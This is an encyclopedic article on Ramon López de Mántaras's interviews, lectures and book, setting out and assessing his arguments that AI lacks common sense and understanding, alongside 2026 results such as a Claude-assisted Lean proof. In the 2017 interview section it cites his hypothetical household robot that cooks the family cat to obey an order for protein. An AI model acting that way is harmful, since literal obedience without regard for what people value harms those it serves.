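# Ramon López de Mántaras's interviews and public lectures on artificial intelligence

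## Who López de Mántaras is and where he has spoken

Ramon López de Mántaras is a Spanish computer scientist who began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in 1975. Spanish and Catalan journalists regularly interview him about it. Born in 1952 in Sant Vicenç de Castellet, in Catalonia, he qualified as a technical engineer at Mondragón in 1973 and finished a doctorate in Toulouse in 1977 with a thesis on robotics. He also took a master's degree at Berkeley and, in 1981, a second doctorate in Barcelona, in computer science. The dates come from Fundación Bankinter's profile *Ramon López de Mántaras*, which lists the Toulouse degree as electrical engineering. CiTIUS, the research centre in Santiago de Compostela whose scientific committee he chairs, lists it as applied physics.

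López de Mántaras founded and directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), the country's main public research body. Carles Sierra was director by June 2019, according to CSIC's press release *De los robots autónomos a la automatización del trabajo* (2019), and López de Mántaras is now an emeritus research professor. His main honours are the American AI association's Robert S. Engelmore award (2011), the European association's Distinguished Service Award (2016) and the Donald E. Walker award (2017). The Walker award made him the first researcher with prizes from the field's three leading international organisations, according to *Artificial intelligence professionals are in high demand* (2017), an interview by the Open University of Catalonia (UOC). He also received Spain's Julio Rey Pastor national research prize in 2018.

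Hosts and editors tend to introduce López de Mántaras by his seniority. *Ramon López de Mántaras*, a speaker's page from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (CCCB), presents him as a pioneer in Spain and Europe. Barcelona Metròpolis' *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak* recounts that he coordinated the group that drew up an AI research strategy for Spain's science ministry and, with Luc Steels, was the driving force behind the Barcelona Declaration, a manifesto on the proper use of AI in Europe. He writes in both Spanish and Catalan. The press calls him for this background, and probably also because he is a public researcher, since many of the other available experts work for firms that sell AI. He has, however, sat on advisory committees for companies as well as governments.

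### The terms

In his July 2024 lecture slides, *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?*, López de Mántaras describes AI as the area of computing that studies intelligent behaviour and tries to replicate it computationally. He distinguishes specific, or narrow, AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI (AGI), which would have the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. One of his examples of specific AI is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He labels specific AI "current AI" and general AI the AI of the future, with a question mark. He made the same distinction in BBVA's *Artificial intelligence is not around the corner* (2017), where he pointed to systems that diagnose better than a doctor but have no general knowledge of medicine.

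The terms "strong" and "weak" AI are often confused with "general" and "specific" AI. Philosophers call an AI strong if it would have a mind, and weak if it only performs tasks that take intelligence in people. López de Mántaras (2018) treats the two distinctions separately in *Towards artificial intelligence*, an essay for the Valencian science journal *Mètode*. This matters because a machine could in principle do nearly everything a person does, and so be general, without having a mind. Evidence about what a machine can do bears much more directly on whether it is general than on whether it has a mind.

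**Superintelligence** means an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People use the word loosely. In a 2019 newspaper report, MIT researcher Brian Subirana gave the example of a program that can tell a man's retina from a woman's, which doctors cannot do. By the definitions above, that program is specific AI. The **technological singularity** is the hypothetical moment when technological progress produces a superintelligence. **Existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

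The remaining terms are from the last few years. A **large language model** is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are based on such models. **Generative AI** is the wider class of systems that produce text, images, sound or code. An **AI agent** carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The word "agent" may not have this meaning in López de Mántaras's popular book on AI because, according to a note in the book, he uses "software", "system", "agent" and "algorithm" interchangeably there.

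Large language models fit his two categories badly. A single model can do several kinds of task, such as translating, writing programs and answering medical questions, but he denies that generative AI is general. The main dispute about his work is over how good his reasons are.

### The 2017 interview with the Open University of Catalonia

The university, known as UOC, interviewed him after he spoke at a seminar on "competent professionals for smart organizations" in early November 2017. It published the interview on 13 December. The questions covered business uses of AI, weapons, jobs and education.

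Asked for AI's main limitations, López de Mántaras said that it could not generalise or understand the world, and that nobody knew how to make it do so. He gave the example of a future household robot whose owner goes out in the morning and orders a dinner rich in protein. The robot finds no meat in the fridge and cooks the cat, because it does not know that a cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. It lacks **common-sense knowledge**, the everyday understanding of objects, people and causes that humans gain by living in the world. But it cooks well and, in his words, "will do almost anything to carry out your orders", so the example also shows the danger of a capable machine taking an instruction literally. When the interviewer brought up Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, he answered that they were not enough.

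López de Mántaras said that assembly-line robots would keep painting the air if the car were missing. He also said that Mercedes had brought people back to its lines because customers now ordered so many variants that a robot cost more than a person. He thought AI would probably create more jobs than it destroyed by 2020, as a consultancy had forecast (2.3 million created and 1.8 million lost). He worried about large companies hiring academics away at "stratospheric" salaries, because companies are driven by profit. He expected autonomous tanks and drones to exist one day. He granted that countries face a real dilemma, since their enemies may not renounce such weapons even if they do, but he still wanted prohibitions so that somebody could be held responsible.

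He also said that the goal of AI is to get a machine to do what a person does, even by completely different means. It need not copy the brain in detail, just as planes do not flap their wings.

### *El País* and *La Vanguardia*

That remark is in tension with what he told *El País* two years later, for a report on whether AI might lead to the singularity (Aldama, 2019), published on 28 July. López de Mántaras appears alongside scientists from Chinese companies, Subirana, the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel and José Dorronsoro of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and Aldama prints the answers without the questions. He was among the most sceptical of the group about superintelligence. He argued that engineers compare computing power with the electrical activity of neurons, but that the brain has more glial cells than neurons, that these cells matter, and that nobody knows how to reproduce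 them. He said a network with as many units as the brain would still leave out the chemistry, and so would "in no case" be a brain.

This argument partly answers Abbeel, who thought that networked computers could match the brain's computing power. It shows that matching that power would not make a machine a copy of a brain. It does not show that a machine must be a copy of a brain to outthink people, and López de Mántaras's own comparison with planes implies that it need not be.

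He also said that a system like those of the AI company DeepMind could learn chess but would forget how to play if its makers reprogrammed it for another task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and he said that nobody yet knew how to make a machine keep learning throughout its life as a person does. Wu Shuang, chief scientist of the Chinese firm Yitu, disagreed with him about the future and was convinced that machines would eventually acquire common sense.

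López de Mántaras was one of the first to sign a petition to ban autonomous weapons. He told Aldama that software struggles to tell an armed person who is surrendering from one who is threatening somebody, and that it is "undignified" to leave the decision to kill to a machine. He feared that automation would deepen inequality, but he was fairly calm about job losses, noting that the most automated societies do not have the most unemployment. Doctors' jobs seemed safe to him because machines have no empathy. He did not rule out machines with feelings, but said they would make humanity "completely obsolete".

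*La Vanguardia* published an article by López de Mántaras on 29 March 2021. *Conscience, Self-conscience and Artificial Intelligence* (Alfonseca, 2021), a post on the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca's blog, excerpts its main argument. López de Mántaras disputed the assumption, held by believers in the singularity, that AI improves exponentially. Hardware did for decades, he argued, but software never has. He wrote that the algorithms of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, were more than thirty years old and had not advanced much conceptually. He attributed the recent successes to more data and faster machines, wrote that "algorithms understand nothing," and said that the media and some of the designers had exaggerated what had been achieved.

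The point about data and hardware was fair, but the one about old algorithms was already weak, because the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, dates from 2017. Alfonseca cited the article to cast doubt on a forecast by Josu Bilbao of Ikerlan, the Basque research centre where López de Mántaras had worked in 1979 and 1980. Bilbao expected intelligent dialogue with machines within three years. OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty months later. Whether Bilbao was right depends on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, a condition that an unnamed language expert had put to Alfonseca.

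### The book of one hundred entries

His longest statement for general readers is the book *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* (López de Mántaras, 2024). According to its acknowledgements, a Catalan publisher invited him in 2021 to write it, and it came out in Catalan in September 2023 and in Spanish a year later. It has a hundred short entries, each on one topic. The selection may surprise readers who know him only from sceptical headlines, because more than sixty entries deal with robots, medicine, climate and wildlife, space, games, the arts and language, and many of them describe things that AI does well. Another nineteen cover social impact, ethics and regulation. His doubts about understanding, consciousness and the singularity appear mostly in the last six, under the heading of great challenges.

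In the preface, he says the main lesson of the field's seventy years is that tasks that looked hard, such as diagnosis, chess and Go, turned out to be achievable, while grasping the deep meaning of language or interpreting a scene did not. He calls acquiring common-sense knowledge the principal problem of AI and says any step from specialised to general systems requires it. He also expected newer work to overtake many of the book's results soon. The preface is dated 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, but the Spanish text refers to the Catalan edition of that September. He or his publisher therefore revised at least part of it later, which makes it a poor guide to what he thought in any particular month.

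### A dated record

López de Mántaras wrote the magazine essay *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* (2020) and the article *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022) for a Catalan technology journal. In 2026 he lectured to the Catalan physics society (abstract in López de Mántaras, 2026). *Computerworld* interviewed him the same year, when Galicia's association of computer engineers made him an honorary member, and the IT company Forgenex summarised the interview in a blog post, *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026). In September he took part in a press briefing on warnings of human extinction, which SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus 'superpoderes' y el relato apocalíptico* (2026) describes.

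| Date | Outlet or venue | Language | Form | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | BBVA website | English | Article by BBVA quoting him | Machines excel at single tasks; common sense is the biggest challenge |
| December 2017 | UOC website | English | Interview by UOC | AI cannot generalise or understand the world |
| 2018 | *Mètode* | English | Essay by López de Mántaras | General AI requires common-sense knowledge |
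| July 2019 | *El País* | Spanish | Report by Aldama, several interviewees | An artificial network will not be a brain; ban autonomous weapons |
| July 2020 | *Investigación y Ciencia* | Spanish | Essay by López de Mántaras | People are handing weighty decisions to machines that understand nothing |
| March 2021 | *La Vanguardia* | Spanish | His own article, excerpted by Alfonseca | AI does not progress exponentially |
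| 2022 | *Revista de Tecnologia* | Catalan | Article by López de Mántaras | Despite its successes, AI remains specific and very limited |
| September 2023 | Cossetània; Lectio in 2024 | Catalan, then Spanish | Book by López de Mántaras | Much works already; general AI is still far off |
| July 2024 | CSIC | Spanish | Lecture slides by López de Mántaras | Today's AI is specific AI |
| January 2026 | Catalan physics society | Catalan | Lecture, abstract by López de Mántaras | Understanding the world takes a body; regulate AI more strictly |
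| 2026 | *Computerworld* | English summary | Interview, summarised by Forgenex | Generative AI costs too much energy; break up the big technology firms |
| September 2026 | SMC España | Spanish | Press briefing with three experts, reported by SMC España | Separate the science from the marketing in talk of extinction |

Some of these entries are better evidence of his views than others. Editors choose the headlines, and do not always pick the point the speaker cared about most. UOC's headline is about the shortage of trained staff, which took up two of his answers near the end. The Forgenex summary puts the words "energy and cognitive dead end" at the top as though he had said them, but they appear in none of the remarks quoted below. Editors also cut what speakers say. Aldama had to fit half a dozen people into one report, so López de Mántaras gets a few sentences on glial cells and no chance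 to answer the obvious objection.

A Brazilian institute republished the *El País* report in Portuguese, Alfonseca translated passages from *La Vanguardia* into English, and Forgenex calls its own text an "analysis and adaptation". These versions are good enough to establish which side he took, but a shift in tone from one year to the next could easily come from a translator. His own essays and lecture texts, such as his 2018 academy speech, are better evidence for the steps of his arguments, because in them he had room to define his terms and give his reasons in order.

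## Why he says machines do not understand and general intelligence is far off

López de Mántaras has made much the same case about machine understanding for roughly ten years, first against programs that play board games and later against language models. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Present AI systems are specific, and cannot carry a skill over from one kind of task to another.
2. General intelligence needs common-sense knowledge, because language and unfamiliar situations both depend on facts that nobody bothers to state.
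3. People acquire that knowledge by acting in the world with a body, and a machine would have to do something similar.
4. A system that learns from text therefore handles language without understanding it.

In his 2024 slides, López de Mántaras gives the example of someone who says they pricked an apple with a needle and that, when they took it out, it had a hole. Grammatically, the hole could be in either object, and needles do have a hole at one end. Yet every listener places it in the apple, which requires knowing that needles are hard, that apples are soft, and that piercing something leaves a hole. Children learn such facts by handling things. He reckons there are many millions of these facts, far too many for anyone to type in.

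A chess program can do nothing with the sentence about the apple, but today's language models place the hole correctly. He says they do this by learning which words tend to follow which in their training texts, and that they know nothing about apples. He calls this "skills without comprehension", adapting a phrase of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. No number of correct answers would therefore refute his argument, which also makes it hard to test.

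López de Mántaras's main argument is that general intelligence requires a body. In *Passat, present i futur de la intel·ligència artificial*, his speech of 19 February 2018 to the Catalan academy, the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, López de Mántaras (2018) argued that a programmer's description of the world means nothing to a machine that has no body. An agent's senses and limbs determine how it can interact with its surroundings, and those interactions shape how it thinks. He credited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, as one of the first to argue this way.

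If bodies shape thought, then a machine with no body, or a very different one, will think differently from people, but its thinking will not necessarily be narrow. López de Mántaras himself drew the milder conclusion, that machines will think differently, at the end of the same speech, where he said that even general AIs would be intelligences alien to our own.

### How the argument changed

He used to be more hopeful. He opened an October 1983 article for a Catalan popular-science magazine with HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*. If such a machine existed, he wrote, people would have to learn to live with another intelligent species. Japan was then running a large project to build an intelligent computer by the early 1990s. He reported that specialists no longer asked whether such projects would succeed, only when, and he plainly agreed. He concluded a little more carefully that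 humanity would quite probably create intelligent machines, but that nobody knew when.

In 1983 López de Mántaras thought the main difficulty was representing large amounts of knowledge in a usable form. He cited the psychologist Jean Piaget for the view that a child's intelligence grows by acquiring knowledge, and did not argue that a machine needed a body. In 2018 he cited Piaget again, but for the idea that robots might mature in stages through contact with their surroundings, as children do. He also thought in 1983 that researchers who treated the mind as information processing did not need to understand the brain cell by cell. In 2019, however, he told *El País* that nobody could reproduce the brain's glial cells.

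The 1983 article also describes an early case of missing common sense. A program at Yale had to summarise a news story which said that the murder of San Francisco's mayor had shaken the city, and it concluded that there had been an earthquake. López de Mántaras told this as a joke about machines making mistakes just as people do, but failures of this kind later became his main evidence that machines do not understand. Forgenex quotes him as saying in 2026 that people in the 1960s had promised human-level AI within 15 or 20 years. That remark would apply equally well to the Japanese project.

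In a short text, *Breus consideracions sobre la intel·ligència artificial*, López Mántaras calls common sense the main problem of AI, as he later did in his book. The text is undated, but he wrote it after the program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go player, so in 2016 at the earliest. In his 2018 speech, he said that a program that plays chess like a grandmaster cannot play draughts, while any human chess player can learn the simpler game in minutes. He complained that most researchers were perfecting separate bricks, such as planning or learning, while too few worked on the architecture needed to build a cathedral from them.

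He also dismissed the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it take it for a human. He objected that the test covers only what can be put into words and leaves out seeing, moving and finding one's way around. He said this years before ChatGPT, so he was not changing his standard in response to machines that had learned to converse.

In his 2022 article for the Catalan technology journal, López de Mántaras wrote that a vision system can identify a person in front of a wall without knowing that people cannot walk through walls. He added that deep learning could not tell causes from effects, so it could not determine that sunrise makes the cock crow and not the reverse. He thought AI had been stuck on common sense for more than fifty years and saw no sign of a solution in the short or medium term. He did expect that, in the medium term, there would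 be systems that could do several tasks very well, probably by combining learning from data with logical reasoning.

Language models could soon do several tasks, which made the comparison with draughts much weaker. He still called the systems specific, but he now relied more on the claim that they do not understand. In an interview with the Catalan terminology journal Terminàlia, given after ChatGPT had become popular, he used the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a word's form, the signifier, and its meaning, the signified. He said that language models train only on the form, so there is "no possibility" of their learning the meaning. He largely agreed with the linguist Emily Bender, who calls them "stochastic parrots". He thought that putting such models into robots might begin to connect words with things.

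He became less categorical about the need for a body. His 2024 slides state that deep understanding requires a machine to learn a model of the world, but he left open whether it could do so without a body. He was firm that generative AI is not the path to general AI. In *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, López de Mántaras (2026) said he would use a lecture to the Catalan physics society on 18 February 2026 to argue that a body is important and to criticise designers for concentrating on rhetoric instead of the understanding of language. He also planned to question exaggerated ideas of AI's potential, repeat that it has skills without comprehension, and end with its dangers and the case for regulation.

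### Whether machines understand

Whether machines understand, whether they can do what intelligent people do, and how soon general AI will come are three different questions. López de Mántaras accepted part of this in 2018, when he said that an AI could be general without being a mind. A machine might do a scientist's whole job without understanding any of it, or understand a good deal and still be too unreliable to employ. He sometimes confuses these questions, and some of his worst predictions come from treating a lack of understanding as a limit on what machines can do.

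The usual reply to his claim that machines do not understand is that text carries a great deal of information about the world. A system that predicts text well enough may therefore have to form some internal model of the things the text describes, such as apples and needles. He also weakened his own argument in the *Terminàlia* interview, where he described large language models as trained on text, images and speech. By that description, they learn from more than the forms of words.

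His claim that machines need a body is open to a similar objection. Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *Physical AI and Common Sense*, an account of a talk he gave at the foundation's forum, gives two examples of machines learning about the physical world. In his own project, a humanoid robot touched a keyboard, listened to the notes and learned which action caused which sound. DeepMind's PLATO system learned from videos that objects continue to exist. The robot supports his view that acting teaches cause and effect, but PLATO counts against the need for a body because it learned without one.

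López de Mántaras conceded to *Terminàlia* that language models understand if the word means only producing text that people find coherent. He thinks this definition is far too shallow, and he is probably right. But a useful standard is whether a system can apply what it has learned to a new situation, which requires more than coherent text and less than the lived experience of biting into an apple.

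His best evidence is a test that applies this middle standard. In his 2024 slides, he reported that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, was right 90% of the time when judging whether chess openings were legal. The testers then swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. In one sample opening, White moves the piece on f1 to e2, which a bishop can do and a knight cannot, so the correct answer changes from yes to no. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 54%, where random guessing would give 50%. Each type of piece still moved as before, so a player who understood the rules should have been able to judge the new openings. He took the result as proof that language models recite and do not reason. That was a reasonable reading of GPT-4's performance on this task, but he applied it to language models in general.

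A 2026 result largely refutes the claim that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar rules. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into small video games it has never seen and leaves it to discover the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between steps and 62.7% in the standard one, as the computer scientist Mikel Galar explained in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI's new Astra model*. The result does not prove that Astra understands in López de Mántaras's sense, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not claim that Astra is a general AI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the test measures only one part of intelligence.

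### What machines can do

López de Mántaras made his clearest prediction about AI's capabilities in mathematics, when he was reacting to AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind whose paper came out in November 2025. He called it an excellent result but said there was no indication that AI would reach advanced mathematical research, with its new concepts and theories, in the short or even the medium term. He added that AI did not understand mathematical concepts at all and could not create solutions to entirely new problems. Sierra, who succeeded him as director of the IIIA, was more impressed, because a formal proof rules out the plausible errors that language models make.

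According to Senén Barro Ameneiro, the director of CiTIUS, AI had solved ten more mathematical problems by August 2026, and computer tools and experts had checked the solutions. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

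The following day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had compared the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge could not have proved something easier by mistake. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independently written programs checked the logic.

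López de Mántaras was therefore wrong that AI could not solve entirely new problems, and his forecast about the medium term proved wrong after about a year. He may still have a point about theory building. Two days after the release, Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood the proof, so it was too early to say whether it contained new concepts or only an enormous calculation. Alpöge also says he guided the approach until near the end.

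The proof also doesn't settle whether Claude understands mathematics. The checking programs verify that each step follows from the ones before, regardless of who or what wrote it. López de Mántaras could call the proof another example of skill without comprehension, and his 2024 slides list theorem proving as an example of specific AI. But "specific" is an odd word for Claude, because Anthropic did not build it just to prove theorems, and people use the same family of models to write programs, translate and plan research.

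According to the Bankinter account, López de Mántaras also holds that current systems cannot make discoveries on their own or form hypotheses from direct experience. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested something close to this by having models try to make progress on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding program, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts.

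Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the experts with less than half the experimental computing, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), but the model is more efficient even at the low end. This is evidence against the claim about hypotheses, and it also weakens the one about cause and effect. Running an experiment means changing something and seeing what happens, much as his robot did at the keyboard, and Opus 5.5 did this without a body. However, all the experiments ran on computers, where results are clean and a failed attempt breaks nothing.

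Models are worse at judging which research is worth doing. In August 2026, Anthropic published a benchmark that tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for chance. So a model can be better than experts at choosing the next experiment but clearly worse at choosing the project. López de Mántaras would expect this unevenness from a system that is not general.

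López de Mántaras's response to Astra in September 2026 was less convincing. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, he said that the model works exclusively on linguistic form, with no real connection to meaning. He then said that some of its most spectacular results depend on tools, memory and components other than a language model, which makes it "neurosymbolic" and therefore not a general AI. These two claims are hard to reconcile, since a system with those extra parts does more than process linguistic form. In 2022 he had also recommended combining learning with symbolic reasoning as the way to more general systems, so if Astra does this, it should count in the system's favour.

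### How soon general AI will come

In 2018 López de Mántaras said that the road to general AI would be long and difficult, and he has never predicted when it will be achieved. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, personally believes his company has already achieved it.

Brockman's opinion is weaker evidence than the test results, because OpenAI gains if investors and customers share it. His opinion also depends on how general intelligence is defined. As López de Mántaras pointed out in his response to Astra, OpenAI has historically used the term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks, and a system might do that without understanding anything.

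The Bankinter account of his talk lists Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among the experts who recognise that current models are not the path to general AI. Someone could agree and still expect the missing ideas within a few years, so López de Mántaras cannot conclude from this that general AI is far off.

His definite predictions about timing, such as those about mathematics, have held up poorly, and his reason for expecting slow progress has weakened. He thought machines would need common sense before they could deal with new problems, but they have begun to solve new problems, whether or not they have it. However, he has said since 2018 that the hardest abilities to achieve are those that require dealing with surroundings nobody has prepared in advance. None of these results comes from a robot in such a setting, like an ordinary kitchen, and a proof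 in Lean or success in a video game cannot show that he is wrong about that.

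## His criticism of exaggerated claims about AI

In July 2020, López de Mántaras published an essay in the popular-science magazine *Investigación y Ciencia* whose title translates as "The new suit of artificial intelligence". The title alludes to Hans Christian Andersen's tale of an emperor who parades naked while the crowd admires his clothes. López de Mántaras wrote that the suit is deep learning and that AI is still naked because it remains very far from general intelligence. He did not think finishing touches or faster computers would change that. Researchers had been building efficient machines for narrow, lucrative purposes, and many scientists, companies and journalists had presented the results as a sign that general AI was near.

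In *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*, López de Mántaras and Brunet describe the history of AI since the 1950s as cycles of promises, enthusiasm, criticism and doubt.

### What he thought people had oversold

His first example is image recognition. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto trained a network to sort 150,000 pictures into a thousand categories with 85% accuracy. Other teams soon reached 98%, and in May 2015 *The Guardian* reported that computers now beat humans at the task. López de Mántaras went back to the study behind the headline, which put human error at 5%. The machine could name five categories for each picture, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. When only its first choice counted, its error rose to 18%. The human figure also came from a single person, and he suggested that the headline should have named that person.

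He was right about the single person, but his comparison of 18% with 5% is unfair. When Russakovsky, Deng, Su and colleagues (2015) measured human performance in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, they let people choose up to five categories too. His stronger evidence is that these networks were fragile. Changing a few pixels, too slightly for anyone to notice, made one network classify a school bus as an ostrich.

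His second example is board games. The lead researcher on AlphaGo had said that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, could create knowledge by itself. A later version, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but its makers had to train a separate network from scratch for each game, so nothing it learned about one game helped it with another.

López de Mántaras also criticized exaggerated claims about machine translation. In 2018 the president of the translation company DeepL credited its networks with "an astonishing sense of understanding". Claims like this drew on studies in which bilingual people rated hundreds of sentences translated by machines and by professional translators. López de Mántaras objected that an average rating can hide a few terrible translations. The raters also saw isolated sentences from news stories and Wikipedia, whose writers try to avoid ambiguity. He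 still thought Google Translate was very useful for getting the gist of a text.

To show what was missing, he told a story about a man called Juan, who has no cash on a Friday night. The only cash machine in his village swallows his card. He then meets a friend, they go to the bar, and he comes home merry. Any reader can work out that the friend paid or the bar gave them credit, and that Juan will not see his card before Monday. López de Mántaras wrote that no system could make such inferences, and that robust conversation with machines on many subjects was still a very distant goal. ChatGPT appeared 28 months later, and today's language models handle stories like Juan's easily. The essay was a good correction to the headlines of its time, but it did not anticipate this progress.

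### Handing over decisions

He worried most that people would believe the headlines and let these systems make important decisions. He named facial recognition, programs that estimate for a judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and, worst of all, autonomous weapons.

He gave three reasons. First, each unusual situation is rare, but there are very many of them, so most hardly appear in the training data, and a system can fail badly when it encounters one. Second, even a system's designers often cannot tell why it gets something right. For example, a network that identifies a cat may have picked up on the ball that often lies next to cats in photographs. Third, people trust one another's judgement partly because they assume others think much as they do, and nobody can assume that about a machine. He concluded that it is reasonable to demand more explanation from a machine than from a person.

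This argument has held up better than his examples because a system that fails unpredictably and cannot explain its decisions is a risk in a courtroom whether or not it understands anything. But the argument does not show that the machine is worse than a judge, because he did not compare their error rates.

### Human words for machines

**Anthropomorphism** means describing a machine as if it had human abilities such as thinking, understanding or wanting. López de Mántaras objects to it because he thinks the descriptions are false, for the reasons given in the previous section, and because they make people trust machines too much. In his interview with Terminàlia, he cited a test in which only 41% of GPT-4's answers to medical questions matched the accepted ones. He also used Daniel Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" for what such systems generate, and said that if forging money is a crime,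 forging people should be one too.

He devoted a lecture to the subject in Santiago de Compostela on 4 June 2026. According to CiTIUS's *The Problem of Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, his examples included the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He compared chatbots' apparent understanding to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines appear to differ in length. The illusion persists even after the lines are measured, and in his view a chatbot likewise still seems to understand even when people know how it works.

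By September he was putting more of the blame on companies. SMC España's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) quotes him as saying that describing the models in human terms makes them look extraordinarily advanced, autonomous and powerful to investors, customers and the public, and that "this anthropomorphism becomes a marketing ploy". In *Ni piensa ni conspira*, Arrilucea (2026) reported a related warning from the same briefing that the way people talk about these tools can affect how much responsibility companies accept. Saying that a program "decided" to do something harmful makes it easier to forget who built and sold it.

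The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the tendency is centuries old and persists even when people know better, companies exploit it but did not create it, and better vocabulary in newspapers will have only a limited effect. Changing the products might help more. SMC España's *El artículo que ChatGPT no quiere que leas* (2026) notes that designers gave chatbots an interface that makes them seem intelligent, conscious and friendly.

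Politicians, as well as companies, use inflated language. A guide from SMC España reports that Donald Trump has ordered databases such as PubMed, the index of medical research, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The guide also defends metaphors up to a point. Biologists write that genes are selfish and that the immune system remembers a virus, and few readers are misled. López de Mántaras himself slipped into describing machines in human terms when he called them "stupid" in 2020.

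His point about marketing explains why a company might exaggerate, but it doesn't show that a particular claim is exaggerated, because companies also profit from true claims. A better check is to restate the claim without the word that attributes a human ability to the system, and see how much is still true. "AlphaGo Zero creates knowledge" becomes "AlphaGo Zero found winning strategies without studying human games", which is true and still impressive. DeepL's "sense of understanding" becomes "DeepL scored well on average on isolated sentences", which is much less than its president implied. By this check, some of the claims he dislikes are marketing and others are only badly worded.

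### From deep learning to the business of generative AI

In 2020 his main complaint was that deep learning's reputation was exaggerated. He suggested only in passing that fierce competition for the translation and voice-assistant markets probably explained the exaggeration.

By 2023, López de Mántaras's criticism centred on the big technology companies. In *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, Sales's collection of his answers for the magazine *Telos*, he said he had not expected these companies to go into generative AI as they had. He had little interest in it because he wanted to do science and thought it brought nobody closer to machines that understand. He said workers in countries such as the Philippines and Pakistan labelled images and cleaned up the models' output for about €0.50 an hour, and concluded that AI is "neither so intelligent nor so artificial". He said he was more pessimistic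 than optimistic for the first time in his life. He added that generative AI was of almost no use to science and that he could not see who was gaining from it in practice.

The claim about science no longer holds. Claude has since helped Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, and Opus 5.5 has chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts.

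His broadest attack came in an interview marking his honorary membership of the Galician college of computer engineers, which, according to CiTIUS, he received at a gala in Santiago on 12 June 2026. Forgenex summarises the interview under a headline about an "energy and cognitive dead end". It quotes him as saying that the AI of more than four years ago was "more cognitively interesting" and that today's AI uses huge amounts of energy and water. He also warned that companies that hand all their software development to such tools will have to pay millions or stop work if OpenAI raises its prices or the network fails. He accused even Anthropic, which presents itself as ethical, of "ethic washing".

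He sounded much less gloomy in *Terminàlia*. Asked whether language models had reached their ceiling as a language technology, he answered that they were "very far" from it. He may have meant hybrid systems, since he then recommended combining the models with older methods that represent knowledge explicitly. He recommended the same in the Galician interview, complaining that the large providers "do not want to change". But he described OpenAI's Astra as neurosymbolic, so by his own account at least one of them has changed.

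### Energy

He put generative AI's consumption at "5 or 10% of the energy consumption of a large country". This is hard to check because the summary does not specify which country, or whether he meant one company or the whole industry. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* that the computing equipment in Colossus 2, the largest data centre operating, could draw 946 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, or some 3% of Spain's annual electricity consumption of roughly 250 terawatt-hours. Two or three such centres would use between 5 and 10% of Spain's electricity, but it would take about 25 to use 5% of the United States'. His estimate is plausible for the industry as a whole, if he was talking about electricity, but it is too vague to support a firm conclusion.

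Companies are partly to blame for the vagueness. In El Español's *Podemos reducir el consumo energético de la IA hasta un 30%* (2026), Vijay Gadepally of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory criticises the lack of openness about how much electricity large models use. Tucho and García de Madariaga (2026) reviewed more than 40 publications on generative AI's environmental impact and found that they concentrate on energy, so López de Mántaras's remark about water probably has less research behind it.

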